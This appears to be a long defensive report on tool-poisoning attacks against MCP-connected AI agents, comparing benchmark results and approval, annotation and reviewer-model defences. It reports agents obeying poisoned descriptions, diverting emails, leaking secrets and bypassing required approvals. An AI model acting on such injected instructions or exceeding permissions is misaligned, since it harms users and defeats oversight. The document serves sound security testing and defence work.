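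Real browsers may not be able to copy the first defence directly. A script that a page loads from another company normally runs with the page's own origin, so the browser would also have to record which script registered each tool. The rule as described also gives priority to whoever registers a name first, which should help an attacker who acts early. The simulation presumably included a record of which origin was rightful. The researchers enforced the rule in a program between the agent and the page, and used a software stand-in for WebMCP instead of Chrome's version.

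They also propose two measures they did not build. First, an agent would discard its plan whenever a tool changed, and check before each call that the tool's identity, owner and definition still matched those it had planned with. Pinning the definition's text alone would not catch a replacement that copied it exactly. Second, the browser would log every registration, replacement and call.

### When a change proves hostile

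The reviewer should save the old and new definitions before removing anything, because the server may return different text later. The next step is to disconnect the server and stop whatever the agent is doing. Microsoft's security guidance for VS Code warns that closing a chat doesn't necessarily stop background commands, other sessions or scheduled tasks. The user should also start a new conversation, since the old one may still contain text from the hostile server.

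Anthropic's *General questions* states that disconnecting a connector ends Claude's access immediately, but any password or key that the server has already received still works. Claude Code deletes its stored access tokens when a user removes a remote server, but doesn't cancel them with the service that issued them. Anthropic tells users to run its logout command before removing the server, because the command cancels the tokens if the service allows it.

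The organisation then has to replace the credentials the attacker could have obtained. These include any it gave the server and any the agent could read while the hostile description was in its context, such as the SSH key in Invariant's first experiment. If the server ran locally, its code may have read anything the user's account could read, and the organisation also has to delete the installed copy. It has to replace the credentials at the services that issued them because, as Microsoft points out, resetting the approvals in the editor does not revoke them.

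Because of shadowing, anyone reviewing past calls has to compare the arguments sent to every tool the agent used, including tools on trusted servers, with what the user asked for. In ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu workspaces, administrators can use OpenAI's compliance interface to retrieve conversations that used apps.

Stored fingerprints narrow the period a reviewer has to search. If the host kept dated copies, the exposure began no earlier than the last fetch that matched. If the host withheld the changed definition from the model, the new description could not have misled the agent. Without such records, the reviewer has to search back to the day someone approved the server.

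## Measuring how often an agent obeys a poisoned description

Reviewers can miss a poisoned description, and pinning then preserves it. Whether it does harm depends largely on the model that reads it. Attack success rates ranged from 0.4 to 49.7 per cent across models in Shaikh and Montaruli's test, so choosing a model is a security decision. But published rates need careful reading, because GPT-4o-mini, an older model, obeyed poisoned descriptions 3 per cent of the time in one study and 62 per cent in another.

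### The first large test

Wang and colleagues built MCPTox, published in August 2025, from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. They used language models to write poisoned tool descriptions for these servers, and people then checked the descriptions. Each of the 1,348 test cases pairs an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool. The researchers put the poisoned description in the agent's system prompt, beside the server's real tools, and recorded which call the model proposed without running it.

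They tested 16 models, four of them both with and without extended reasoning, which makes 20 settings. The average attack success rate was 36.5 per cent. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8 per cent, and Qwen3-14B without reasoning had the lowest, 5.1 per cent.

Attacks that altered the arguments of a call the user wanted, like the one that misdirected Thursday's minutes, succeeded most often, at 46.7 per cent, and are also the hardest to spot in a log. Attacks that redirected the agent to a different call succeeded 36.7 per cent of the time when the user had asked for what the poisoned tool claimed to do, and 26.7 per cent when the user had asked for something else. Wang and colleagues think altered arguments are harder for a model to notice because the call still fits the request.

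The models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3 per cent. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction, but in 18.9 per cent of failures the description misled the model into calling the poisoned tool instead of a trusted one. MCPTox counts these cases as failures because the attack was meant to be stealthy, so its success rates understate how often the descriptions influenced the models.

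Wang and colleagues also took attacks from InjecAgent, an older test suite that hides instructions in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B, these attacks succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time with reasoning and never without it, compared with 41.8 per cent with reasoning and 14.0 per cent without it for MCPTox's own attacks. They attribute this to a tool result being the newest text in the context when the model reads it, whereas a description is one of many that were there from the start. They tested only this one small model. Still, a supplier who tests an agent with attacks written for web pages or tool results could report a rate near zero for an agent that readily obeys poisoned descriptions.

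### Running the calls

Shaikh and Montaruli went further and let the agents run their tool calls. They connected each agent to a trusted server with three tools for files and two for web requests, and to a hostile server with poisoned tool definitions. The agent could also reach a folder containing a planted secret. A separate web server stood in for the attacker's and logged every request it received. They then gave the agent a harmless task and recorded what it did.

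They repeated this for 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 set-ups (11 agent frameworks, plus OpenAI's programming interface used directly). Of the 9,720 combinations, 9,215 gave a valid result, and the attack succeeded in 2,113 of those, or 22.9 per cent. The rate was slightly higher, at 27.2 per cent, for the 26 scenarios that the researchers class as direct tool poisoning. Some of the others used different routes, such as tool results.

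The researchers sorted the successes by the strongest evidence for each:

| Evidence | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent a harmful call | 1,371 | 64.9% |
| The attacker's web server received a request, but not the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
| The attacker's web server received the secret | 255 | 12.1% |

More than 255 of the attacks mattered. In 1,067 of the 1,371 cases in the first row, the agent called a tool on the hostile server, which recorded the call and returned a dummy reply. No web request could follow, but a real attacker would already have received whatever the agent put in the arguments. In another 290 cases, the agent read the planted file, which involves no network traffic.

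The researchers ran all 9,720 combinations twice. The overall rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points, but 635 combinations had a different verdict the second time. Averages from this test are therefore fairly stable. A single blocked attack, such as a supplier might show in a demonstration, is weak evidence that the agent would block it again.

The success rates by model, grouped by developer, were:

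| Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 0.4%; Opus 4.8, 1.5%; Sonnet 5, 1.9%; Haiku 4.5, 12.5%; Sonnet 4.5, 14.5% |
| DeepSeek | R1, 3.6%; V3.2, 44.0% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B, 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B, 38.1% |
| Mistral | Large 2, 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B, 34.3%; Large 3, 43.7% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5, 24.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout, 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick, 44.1% |
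| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B, 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro, 49.7% |

Small differences near the top of this table mean little. The attack succeeded in 2 of 465 valid results for Fable 5 and 8 of 530 for Opus 4.8. It succeeded in 245 of 493 for Nova Pro, and the gap between that rate and either of the others is far too large to be chance.

### Why nine frameworks scored alike

Nine of the 12 set-ups had overall rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent, including OpenAI's interface with no framework, at 25.3 per cent. The researchers also read the code and found that frameworks simply pass descriptions to the model, which would explain the similar rates.

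The other three differed for reasons unrelated to detecting attacks:

- **Pydantic AI, 16.6 per cent.** Its refusal of duplicate tool names stopped 250 combinations before the model saw anything. The researchers counted these as resistance. Without them, the rate would be 25.0 per cent, in line with the nine.
- **AG2, 4.6 per cent.** The rate is low because AG2 rarely completed outgoing calls. Of its 37 recorded successes, 24 were reads of the planted file. Shaikh and Montaruli advise against treating AG2 as a hardened product, because a different way of connecting its tools would let the calls through.
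- **smolagents, 34.4 per cent.** This framework presents tools to the model as Python objects and has the model write code to use them. The researchers think this bypasses safety training that used ordinary tool definitions, though they did not test that explanation separately.

The framework affects the rate for some models, even though the averages for the nine set-ups were close. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine, and the median model's by 10.2 points, but these differences largely cancelled out in the averages.

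*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tests attacks hidden in files, terminal output and similar material, also found that the surrounding software affects whether an attack succeeds. The researchers took attacks that had succeeded in a simple agent with a single command-line tool and repeated them, with the same models and tasks, in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Only 102 of 456 succeeded again. Some would probably have failed on a second try in the original agent too, so the change of software may not explain the whole drop. The result is still a good reason to test the combination of model and host that the organisation will use.

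### Models that named the attack and obeyed it

Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed the attacker in 10 combinations. In four of these, it described the instruction as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. A host that stopped whenever the model raised such a warning would have prevented only those four.

A warning in the agent's reply therefore doesn't prove that the attack failed, so testers and incident investigators have to check the tool calls. Counting only explicit refusals would also understate resistance. Opus 4.8 resisted in 522 combinations but explicitly refused, citing the poisoned description, in only 223 of them. Its refusal rate was still much higher than any in MCPTox, where every model refused in less than 3 per cent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly refused 17 times and obeyed 77 times. The most susceptible models, including Nova Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, obeyed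 without showing any sign that they recognised the attack.

### The same model with very different rates

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) also ran real tools in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*. They built 2,000 test cases from 65 user tasks, 304 ordinary tools and 405 hostile ones, and tested ten models. They decided whether an attack had succeeded by inspecting the agent's workspace afterwards, for example to see whether a phone number in a file had changed.

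The paper's average success rate of 40.35 per cent covers 12 types of attack, most of which use something other than a poisoned description. The most successful type, at 76.5 per cent, used a tool that asked for information it didn't need, which in the paper's example is just the name of the model. For instructions in a tool description alone, the average was 20.21 per cent, ranging from zero for Llama 3.3 70B to 66.89 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

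A single figure for "prompt injection" can mislead a buyer because a model may resist one type of attack and not another. GPT-5 followed instructions in a false error message 1.3 per cent of the time, but followed those in a poisoned description 48.9 per cent of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 64.9 per cent for the error message and 2.6 per cent for the description.

| | MCPTox | MCP Security Bench | Cross-framework test |
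|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Shaikh and Montaruli |
| Models | 20 settings of 16 models | 10 | 18 |
| Test cases | 1,348 | 2,000 | 45 scenarios in each of 12 set-ups |
| What counts as success | The model proposes a harmful call to a trusted tool | The attacker's aim is achieved in the workspace | The agent sends a harmful call, or the attacker's web server receives a request |
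| Average for all attacks | 36.5% | 40.35% | 22.9% |
| Average for poisoned descriptions | 36.5% | 20.21% | 27.2% |

The averages can't show that agents became safer between 2025 and 2026, because the models, attacks and definitions of success all differ. For example, GPT-4o-mini obeyed poisoned descriptions 61.8 per cent of the time in MCPTox but 2.6 per cent of the time in Zhang and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that MCPTox's attacks were written for each server's own tools, while Zhang and colleagues combined six attack goals with many different tools.

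DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9 per cent in MCPTox but 3.6 per cent in the cross-framework test. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often agents completed the same tasks without an attack, so a low rate in their test could mean that a model resisted or that it rarely managed to call tools. R1 and Gemma 3 each had the same rate in all nine similar set-ups, which would fit the second explanation. Apparent resistance is not a good reason to choose either model without evidence that it can do the work.

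Zhang and colleagues try to account for usefulness by multiplying the share of user tasks completed under attack by the share of attacks that failed. GPT-5 did best, completing 84.3 per cent of the tasks and resisting 62.8 per cent of the attacks, for a score of 53.0 per cent. But the score treats usefulness and resistance as interchangeable. A model that completes every task and obeys half the attacks gets 50 per cent, the same as one that completes half the tasks and obeys no attacks. For an agent with access to email or payments, a buyer would do better to set a limit on the attack success rate first and then compare usefulness among the models that meet it.

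### Whether more capable models are more vulnerable

MCPTox and MCP Security Bench both suggest that more capable models are often easier to mislead. The proposed explanation is that developers train agents to read instructions and carry them out with tools, which is also what an agent does when it obeys a poisoned description. A weak model may misunderstand the attacker's instruction or fail to complete the call.

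The best evidence for this in MCPTox is that all four Qwen3 models were more vulnerable with reasoning switched on, and their average rate rose from 15.0 to 44.5 per cent. The evidence on model size is weaker. Wang and colleagues point out that the 32-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than the 8-billion one, but the 14-billion model was less vulnerable than either, and the 235-billion model was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

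Across the ten models in Zhang and colleagues' results, those that completed more user tasks also tended to obey more attacks, with a correlation of about 0.8 between the two overall rates. Part of this may reflect skill with tools, which both the tasks and the attacks required. For poisoned descriptions alone, the correlation is only about 0.3, which is too weak to mean much with ten models.

Results from 2026 differ by developer. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, obeyed poisoned descriptions less than 2 per cent of the time, compared with more than 12 per cent for its two models of the 4.5 generation. Mistral's Large 3, by contrast, obeyed about twice as often as its predecessor, Large 2, and more often than the much smaller Ministral. Neither a general rule that more capable models are more vulnerable nor a rule that newer models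 are safer fits both developers' results.

Tests of instructions hidden in other material also gave mixed results. Among the OpenAI models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, GPT-5 obeyed 26.3 per cent of the time, compared with 12.6 per cent for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4 per cent for the small GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often carried out the hidden instruction as if it were a necessary step in the user's task, which it completed in 94.3 per cent of attacked runs. Larger models were more resistant in the Llama and Gemma families, but the larger of the two Qwen2.5 models was less resistant. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that Claude Sonnet 4.6's low rate of 3.2 per cent came from runs that a spending limit had cut short.

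Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks succeeded in their public contest with the models' scores on graduate-level science questions. More capable models were slightly more robust, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on the science questions, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. When the researchers replayed successful attacks, Kimi K2 was a little more resistant with reasoning than without it, whereas MCPTox found the opposite for Qwen3.

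Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that each developer's investment in safety training best predicts resistance. This fits the pattern, but they did not measure that investment directly. They note that models may also differ in how they process text or in how many similar attacks their training included. In practice, a model's size, release date and ordinary benchmark scores cannot replace a test of tool poisoning on that exact model.

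### What the tests leave out

The scenarios in the cross-framework test come from published techniques, and every model was tested on the same ones. A developer may have trained a model on these attacks or similar ones. Such a model would do well in the test but perhaps less well against new attacks.

Each scenario also consisted of one user request. A real agent may work for hours, add servers along the way and reread its tool descriptions at every step, and the test did not measure how often an agent obeys a poisoned description in such sessions. The test measured only attempts to obtain information, so an agent that deleted a file on the attacker's instructions, without reading the secret or contacting the attacker, would have passed.

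The attackers couldn't adapt by seeing a model's answer, changing the description and trying again, as a real attacker could with a copy of a popular host. This matters because *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that a capable adaptive attacker can reliably make models follow instructions in tool results, even models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks.

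Errors particularly affect the best score, which is Fable 5's. In about 70 of its combinations, the provider's content filter refused the request before the model produced any output. Shaikh and Montaruli excluded these as errors. Counting them as successful attacks would have raised Fable 5's rate from 0.4 to 13.5 per cent. That would be too harsh, since nothing leaked, but the user's harmless task also went undone. The refusals showed up as errors mainly in two frameworks, CrewAI and Pydantic AI, so the others may have recorded similar refusals as resistance. If so, Fable 5's low rate is partly due to the filter, and an organisation that uses the model through a service without that filter might see a different rate.

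The test, run on 22–24 July 2026, also predates Anthropic's release of Fable 5.1. That model's system card reports results for other kinds of prompt injection, but they can't replace a test of poisoned descriptions.

### Reading the result of a local test

An organisation can test its own agent with a published suite such as mcpvenom, which Shaikh and Montaruli have released as open-source software. The tests should run in an isolated environment with fake secrets and accounts.

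Suppose the agent resists all 300 attacks in such a test. If the true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence, set that chance to 5 per cent:

**(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent**

An agent that obeyed one attack in 100 would get through 300 trials without obeying any about one time in 20. For more than about 30 trials, 3 ÷ *n* gives nearly the same answer. Medical researchers use this shortcut, the "rule of three", when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to such research, recommends it but warns that finding no cases doesn't show that a treatment is free of the side effect.

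| Independent trials with no success | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 45 | 6.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Repeated trials are often not fully independent. Running 45 scenarios seven times gives 315 trials, but a model that resists a scenario once will usually resist it again. If the repeats always gave the same result, the test would contain only 45 independent trials, and a rate of 6.4 per cent would still be plausible. New scenarios and different user tasks add more information than repeats.

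A rate of 1 per cent can also be too high, because a poisoned description may be in the agent's context on every task until someone removes the server. If each task carried an independent 1 per cent chance of harm, the chance of harm at least once in 200 tasks would be about 87 per cent.

The calculation applies only to attacks like those in the test. However many times the test is repeated, it doesn't show how the agent would respond to a different kind of attack or to an attacker who studies it first. A suite made up of attacks that fooled weak models may also be too easy to reveal much about a strong one. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest, none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against every other model 44 to 81 per cent of the time.

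The tester also has to make sure that the test could have detected a success. Several checks help:

- Run the same tasks without any attack. An agent that can't complete them hasn't shown that it can resist.
- Run the suite on a model with a known high success rate. If that model passes too, something is probably wrong with the set-up.
- Confirm that the poisoned description reached the model. A host that loads tools on demand may never have shown it.
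- Read the arguments of every call, including calls to trusted tools, and count errors and refusals by the provider separately.
- When testing a defence, measure the agent without it as well. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such defences, a fixed attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3 per cent of the time, so even a useless defence would have looked excellent on that model.

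The result applies only to the configuration tested. Eight of the 18 model names in the cross-framework test had no date, so the provider could later serve a different version under the same name. The organisation should record the exact version where the provider offers one, and repeat the test when the model, the host or its settings change.

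## Asking the user to approve tool calls

Any model may sometimes obey a poisoned description, and many hosts rely on the user to stop the harmful call. A host can ask for permission once for each tool (per-tool approval) or each time a tool is about to run (per-call approval).

Per-tool approval lets the user keep out a tool that the agent shouldn't have, such as a payment tool in an agent meant for research. It can also expose a poisoned description if the host displays the full text and the user reads it. It can't catch an altered argument, because the user decides before the agent has written any arguments. Per-call approval comes late enough to catch altered arguments and unexpected extra calls. When the calculator's description diverts Thursday's minutes, though, the calculator never runs, so the host only asks the user to approve `send_email`, a trusted tool that the user has just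 asked the agent to use.

Many hosts combine per-call and per-tool approval. VS Code's *Use tools in chat* describes a dialog in which the user can approve a tool for a single use, the current session, the current workspace or all future calls. Cursor lets the user run the call once, allow the tool everywhere or skip the call, according to a reply in the thread *Granular approval options for terminal commands and MCP tool calls* on its forum. In both editors, one click on a per-call prompt can grant per-tool approval.

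The Model Context Protocol specification states that a human "should" always be able to deny a tool call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation that a product may depart from for good reason, so a host that never asks the user may still comply. The specification leaves the interface to the host. It recommends confirmation prompts for operations in general in one place and only for sensitive operations in another, and it does not define which operations are sensitive.

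### What the prompt has to show

Suppose the agent is about to send the minutes to the attacker, and the host displays only the tool's name:

```
Allow the agent to use send_email?
```

The user would see exactly the same prompt if the agent had the right address. Another host might display the arguments too:

```
Allow the agent to use send_email?

To:       records@example.net
Subject:  Thursday's minutes
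Body:     ...
```

A user who asked for the email to go to dana@example.com can now notice the wrong recipient and refuse.

In Invariant Labs' April 2025 demonstrations, Cursor asked the user to confirm a call to the adding tool but displayed only a summarised tool name. The user could open a longer view, but it left out part of the input, including the SSH key that the agent was about to send to the hostile server.

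*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* compares seven hosts as they were in November 2025. It rates the visibility of arguments as high only in Cline, a coding extension. Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Continue are rated partial, meaning users might have to scroll to see everything. Cursor and Langflow, a tool for building agents, are rated low. The paper also reports that Cline's users had to scroll sideways to read complete values, so Cline's high rating may be generous.

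A host can also stop showing information that it used to show. In July 2026, Cursor users complained on its forum that approval prompts no longer showed any arguments for MCP tools. One user wanted to check a database command before allowing it but could see only the tool's name. Cursor's staff confirmed the fault in the thread *Reading content of mcp tool calls*. Complaints in the main thread, *Can not see call args in mcp tool calls*, continued through several releases over about a month, until a user reported that version 3.15.12, a nightly test build of 7 August, had fixed the problem.

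In the meantime, Cursor's staff advised users to have the agent state the exact arguments in the chat before making a risky call. This helps against accidental errors but is weak protection against tool poisoning, because the misled agent writes the statement. In Invariant's email experiment, the agent never mentioned the changed recipient outside the call's arguments.

VS Code shows the arguments when the user expands the dialog, according to VS Code's *Use tools with agents*. The user can't edit them there, and has to reject a wrong call and tell the agent what to change. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, offers an MCP gateway between agents and servers that can require confirmation for each call. According to Docker's *MCP access policies*, the prompt shows the server and the reason for asking, but not the raw arguments. After the user agrees, the gateway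 checks that the request is still the one it evaluated. A user could therefore approve the diverted email without seeing the address, and the check wouldn't stop it because the request hasn't changed.

Some agents don't ask for approval when their settings suggest they will. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. When they set Claude's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", it sometimes created a draft without asking. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail without asking.

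Anyone choosing a host can test it by connecting a harmless server and calling a tool with a long argument under each setting. The fault in Cursor is a good reason to repeat the test after updates.

### What a careful user can still miss

An approval prompt shows what the agent is about to do, but not the text that led to it. The prompt for the diverted email doesn't show that a calculator was involved. Refusing the call leaves the poisoned description in the model's context, where it can influence the next attempt or a call to another tool. A user who catches a suspicious call should therefore stop the task and look for the source of the instruction, instead of just correcting the address.

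The user may also be unable to judge a call's arguments. If the request named only "Dana", for example, the user may not know whether an unfamiliar address belongs to Dana. Database commands and account numbers are even harder to judge, and Invariant points out that a model can encode stolen data, so the user would see only meaningless characters. A host could mark any recipient that appears in neither the user's request nor the user's address book. Attackers can also target the approval dialog itself to make a harmful call look routine.

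The agent doesn't ask for approval when the user has already given permission. If the user chose "always allow" for `send_email` last month, the agent can send the minutes to the attacker without a prompt. Pinning wouldn't trigger a new one, because the mail tool's own definition hasn't changed. Such permissions can be hard to withdraw. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found that a session still had access to a folder when they reopened the session later, and they found no way to revoke that access within the app.

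Many users give broad permissions of this kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any command. Another 43 per cent had rules for Python or similar interpreters, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing any command, because a program in such a language can do almost anything a command can.

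### Approval by habit

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which can require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93 per cent. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic contrasts the approval rate with the 39 per cent of Claude's plans that users reject, but users may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous.

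A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

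The testers had less to lose than people working on their own code, the experiment used commands rather than MCP calls, and Anthropic was comparing human review with a product that replaces it. Even so, testers approved the dangerous command so often that a host shouldn't treat a click on "allow" as strong evidence that somebody checked the call. Fatigue explains only part of this, because more than four in five testers approved the command even early in a session.

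### Asking only about calls with outside effects

A hypothetical agent makes 200 tool calls in an eight-hour day, and 12 of them have outside effects, such as sending an email, deleting a file or paying a bill.

| | Ask about every call | Ask about the 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts a day | 200 | 12 |
| Average time between prompts | 2.4 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Time spent, at 10 seconds a prompt | 33 minutes | 2 minutes |
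| Time until the 50th prompt | 2 hours | More than 4 days |

With only 12 prompts a day, a user could spend a full minute on each. But users might not do so, given how few of Anthropic's testers caught the command early in a session.

The other 188 calls run without a prompt, so the host has to identify correctly which calls need approval. Invariant's adding tool received private files in its free-text note, even though a rule based on what tools are supposed to do would class addition as harmless. The host should therefore count any call that sends free text to a third-party server as sending data out. For an agent with many remote tools, this could bring back a lot of the prompts, unless the tools' input schemas don't allow free text.

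Users also care about when prompts appear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming steps during a task to confirming everything at the end. This preference doesn't show that they caught more errors, but a user who is prompted before an email is sent can still stop it.

### Labels supplied by the server

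To ask only about calls that send, delete or pay, a host has to know which tools do these things. An MCP server can supply this information in annotations, four of which describe a tool's behaviour:

| Annotation | What "true" claims | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, rather than only add to it | True |
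| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside people or systems | True |

A host that follows the protocol's defaults assumes that a tool without annotations may destroy data and may return text from unknown sources. In a March 2026 article, the Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote that many servers supply no annotations and that hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

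A host could use these labels to skip the prompt for read-only tools, but a hostile server can falsely label a tool read-only. While reviewing the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use a label it can't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The specification adopted a compromise: every annotation is a hint, and each host decides how much weight to give it based on what it knows about the server.

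An untrusted label is less of a problem when it makes the host more careful. If an untrusted server marks a tool as destructive, for example, the host loses little by adding a warning. But an untrusted label isn't a good enough reason to skip an approval prompt.

The maintainers advise hosts to use untrusted annotations only as information for the user and to base safety guarantees on controls such as network restrictions. Few hosts made this distinction in March 2026. Most treated a server as trusted once it was installed, and none displayed annotations in approval prompts.

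Even a truthful label wouldn't have stopped the email from being diverted. The calculator's code only adds numbers, so its author could honestly label `add` as read-only.

One of Docker's example rules requires confirmation for every tool on a named server except those labelled read-only, so unlabelled tools also need confirmation. A tool wrongly labelled read-only could still avoid confirmation if the organisation allows read-only calls, and Docker describes the labels as advisory. For a third-party server, the person who vets the tools can assign the categories and store them with the pinned definitions, rather than rely on these labels.

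A model can do this sorting too, though with more errors. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had Claude Sonnet 5 classify tools from their names, descriptions and input schemas. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model's main category matched people's labels 90 per cent of the time. In a simulation of rules that banned a given kind of action, the model's errors let through 14 per cent of the tools that should have been blocked and blocked 4 per cent of those that should have been allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user only reduced the share wrongly let through from 14 to 11 per cent, because the model was often confidently wrong. Yan did not test deliberately misleading descriptions, and concludes that the classifier is too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own.

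### Rules that users set in advance

Yan also ran a controlled study of how people outside the software industry supervise an agent. Each of the 113 participants followed a simulated agent through the same 18 actions. The prompts described the data, recipient or amount in plain language. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

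One group of participants decided whether to allow each action. A second group decided only on actions that a model had already selected. The rest set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Every action | Model chose when to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
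| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions and setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions that users approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The participants who set rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 such actions without a prompt. "Never" is therefore more useful than "ask" for actions an agent has no reason to take, such as posting in public.

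As the middle column shows, participants approved nearly half of the seven unrequested actions, even though the model had flagged all of them. This should worry anyone whose system passes doubtful calls to the user.

The comparison between groups has some weaknesses. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the random assignment, and the difference between that group and the model group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The agent also took the unrequested actions on its own, with no attacker involved. Users may have welcomed some of these actions, since at least 84 per cent of each group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight.

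People who decided on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones, compared with the 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. Plain language and a short session may have helped, but the two groups and their tasks differed too much to be sure.

### A second model as reviewer

A host can also have a second model compare each call with the user's request. Chrome for Developers calls this model a critic and advises giving it the request, the tool's name and the arguments, but not any untrusted text that may have misled the agent. A critic could catch the diverted email because the request contains dana@example.com and the call contains records@example.net.

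Claude Code's auto mode works in a similar way. The reviewing model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a misled agent can't persuade the reviewer to allow its call, and removes tool results because they may contain injected instructions. Reading files and editing files within the project need no review. For most other actions, the reviewer first gives a quick yes-or-no answer that leans towards blocking. If that answer is to block, the reviewer reasons about the call before making a final decision. When a call is blocked, the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

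In this design, the reviewer never receives the results of the agent's lookups. If the request says only "Dana" and the agent looks up the address, the reviewer can't tell whether that address is genuine. Anthropic acknowledges the same problem with a computing job's identifier, which the agent might have found or made up.

Anthropic has published several error rates. The first three come from the earlier article and the other two from August 2026, after changes to the system:

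| Test | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 0.4% of harmless calls blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the study with testers | 11% missed |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 7% missed, down from 12% |

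The 17 per cent miss rate is the most realistic but also the least certain, because it comes from only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The second look keeps the rate of false alarms low. The quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless calls, or about 17 false alarms on the invented day of 200 calls instead of roughly one.

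In the study with testers, the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed. If either could have stopped a command, 943 of the 1,053 (89.6 per cent) would have been stopped, compared with 89.0 per cent for the reviewer alone. A second check by someone who approves out of habit therefore adds almost no protection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

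An outside test was much less favourable. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that in 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in running software systems, auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. Many risky changes got through because they were file edits, which skipped the review.

There is less evidence about prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time without auto mode, so the test could hardly show what it added. The difference was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on that model succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Codex's own reviewing model.

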